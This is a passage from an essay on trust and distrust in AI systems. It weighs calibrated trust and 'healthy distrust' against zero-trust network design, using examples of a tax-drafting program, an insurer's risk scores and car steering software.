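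Distrust can also be useful to people who do have a decision to make. Paaßen and colleagues cite experiments in which people in a distrustful frame of mind handled unusual situations, where routine methods fail, better than trusting people did. They add that a person who supervises an AI system must expect that it might fail, or she will never step in. But they also cite evidence that distrustful people reject true information as well as false, so a clerk who always distrusted the system would discard many good drafts.

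Lee and See's account of trust doesn't quite cover this problem, though a defender of calibration might say it does because it includes a machine's purpose among the grounds for trust. By purpose, Lee and See meant use as the designer intended, and the insurer may be using its system in exactly that way. Wischnewski and colleagues concede that their survey covers only whether trust matches capability.

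A better defence of calibrated trust is to ask, as Mayer and colleagues wanted, what we trust somebody *to do*. The customer can have good reason to trust the system to estimate her risk accurately and to distrust the insurer's fairness. Healthy distrust would then be calibrated trust that covers the insurer as well as the system. The word "healthy" supports this reading, since it requires some standard for telling good distrust from bad. Paaßen and colleagues accept that distrust has to rest on something else the person trusts, such as a doctor's own experience of a diagnosis. But they also include unease that comes before any reasoning, and it is hard to see how they would separate that from prejudice.

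They also raise the objection that healthy distrust might delay useful systems while institutions wait for everybody to get over their doubts. They reply that the record of discrimination, data theft and surveillance makes the delay worthwhile for many present uses of AI. This is convincing for the insurer's scores, but less so for a tool that reliably finds tumours, because people may die during the delay.

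Distrust may also do the customer little good. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people often have to accept a system they distrust because an employer or a welfare office requires it, and that many lack the time or knowledge to form well-grounded doubts. They conclude that individuals need help from institutions and regulators. A designer could also help by giving the customer the reasons for her score and a person she can appeal to, neither of which requires her to trust anyone more.

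### Granting nothing by default

Network security engineers have a design called "zero trust", which sounds like the opposite of total trust. In an older office network, the defences were at the edge, and anyone who got past them could reach most of the machines inside. A zero-trust network doesn't grant access just because a request comes from inside. When Martin's laptop asks for the payroll file, the network checks who he is, whether the laptop is secure and whether his job requires that file. It then opens only that file, and checks again at the next request. A thief with his password might get one file instead of the whole firm's records.

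The name "zero trust" is misleading. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), calls the procedure for deciding on each request a "trust algorithm". The network routinely grants access, but only on evidence about the particular request. Everyone also depends on the component that makes these decisions. That component is "trusted" in Ross Anderson's sense, because its failure could expose everything.

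Helen could apply the same principle to her program. She could let it open only the current client's file, and let it draft returns but not submit them. Limits like these reduce the harm the program can do, though they don't make it more accurate. If they cut the loss from an error from £1,000 to £100, then checking a program that is right 99 percent of the time saves only 80p a draft, and the clerks can sensibly leave its drafts unread. So a system that grants nothing by default can make total trust reasonable within the limits it sets.

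The analogy fails because an action can be permitted without being correct. A network can establish that Martin may open the payroll file, but not that he will enter the right salaries. A car's computers can likewise confirm that a command came from the genuine steering program, but not that the command is a good one. The network's checks are also automatic, use almost no resources and don't lapse through boredom, whereas a driver who tried to verify every movement of the wheel would be worse off than if she steered the car herself.

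Those who favour calibration can add that somebody still has to set the permissions. Helen needs a realistic idea of what the program does well before she can decide that it may draft returns but not submit them. If she trusts it too much, she will set the limits too wide, and if she trusts it too little, it will save her no work. Under zero trust, she makes this judgement when she sets the rules, which is better than making it on a busy afternoon in January.

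Refusal is also much safer on a network than on a road. If the network wrongly denies Martin's request, he loses an hour. If a car at 110 kilometres an hour rejected its steering program's next command, it would have to do something else at once, and the driver would be vulnerable to that action instead.
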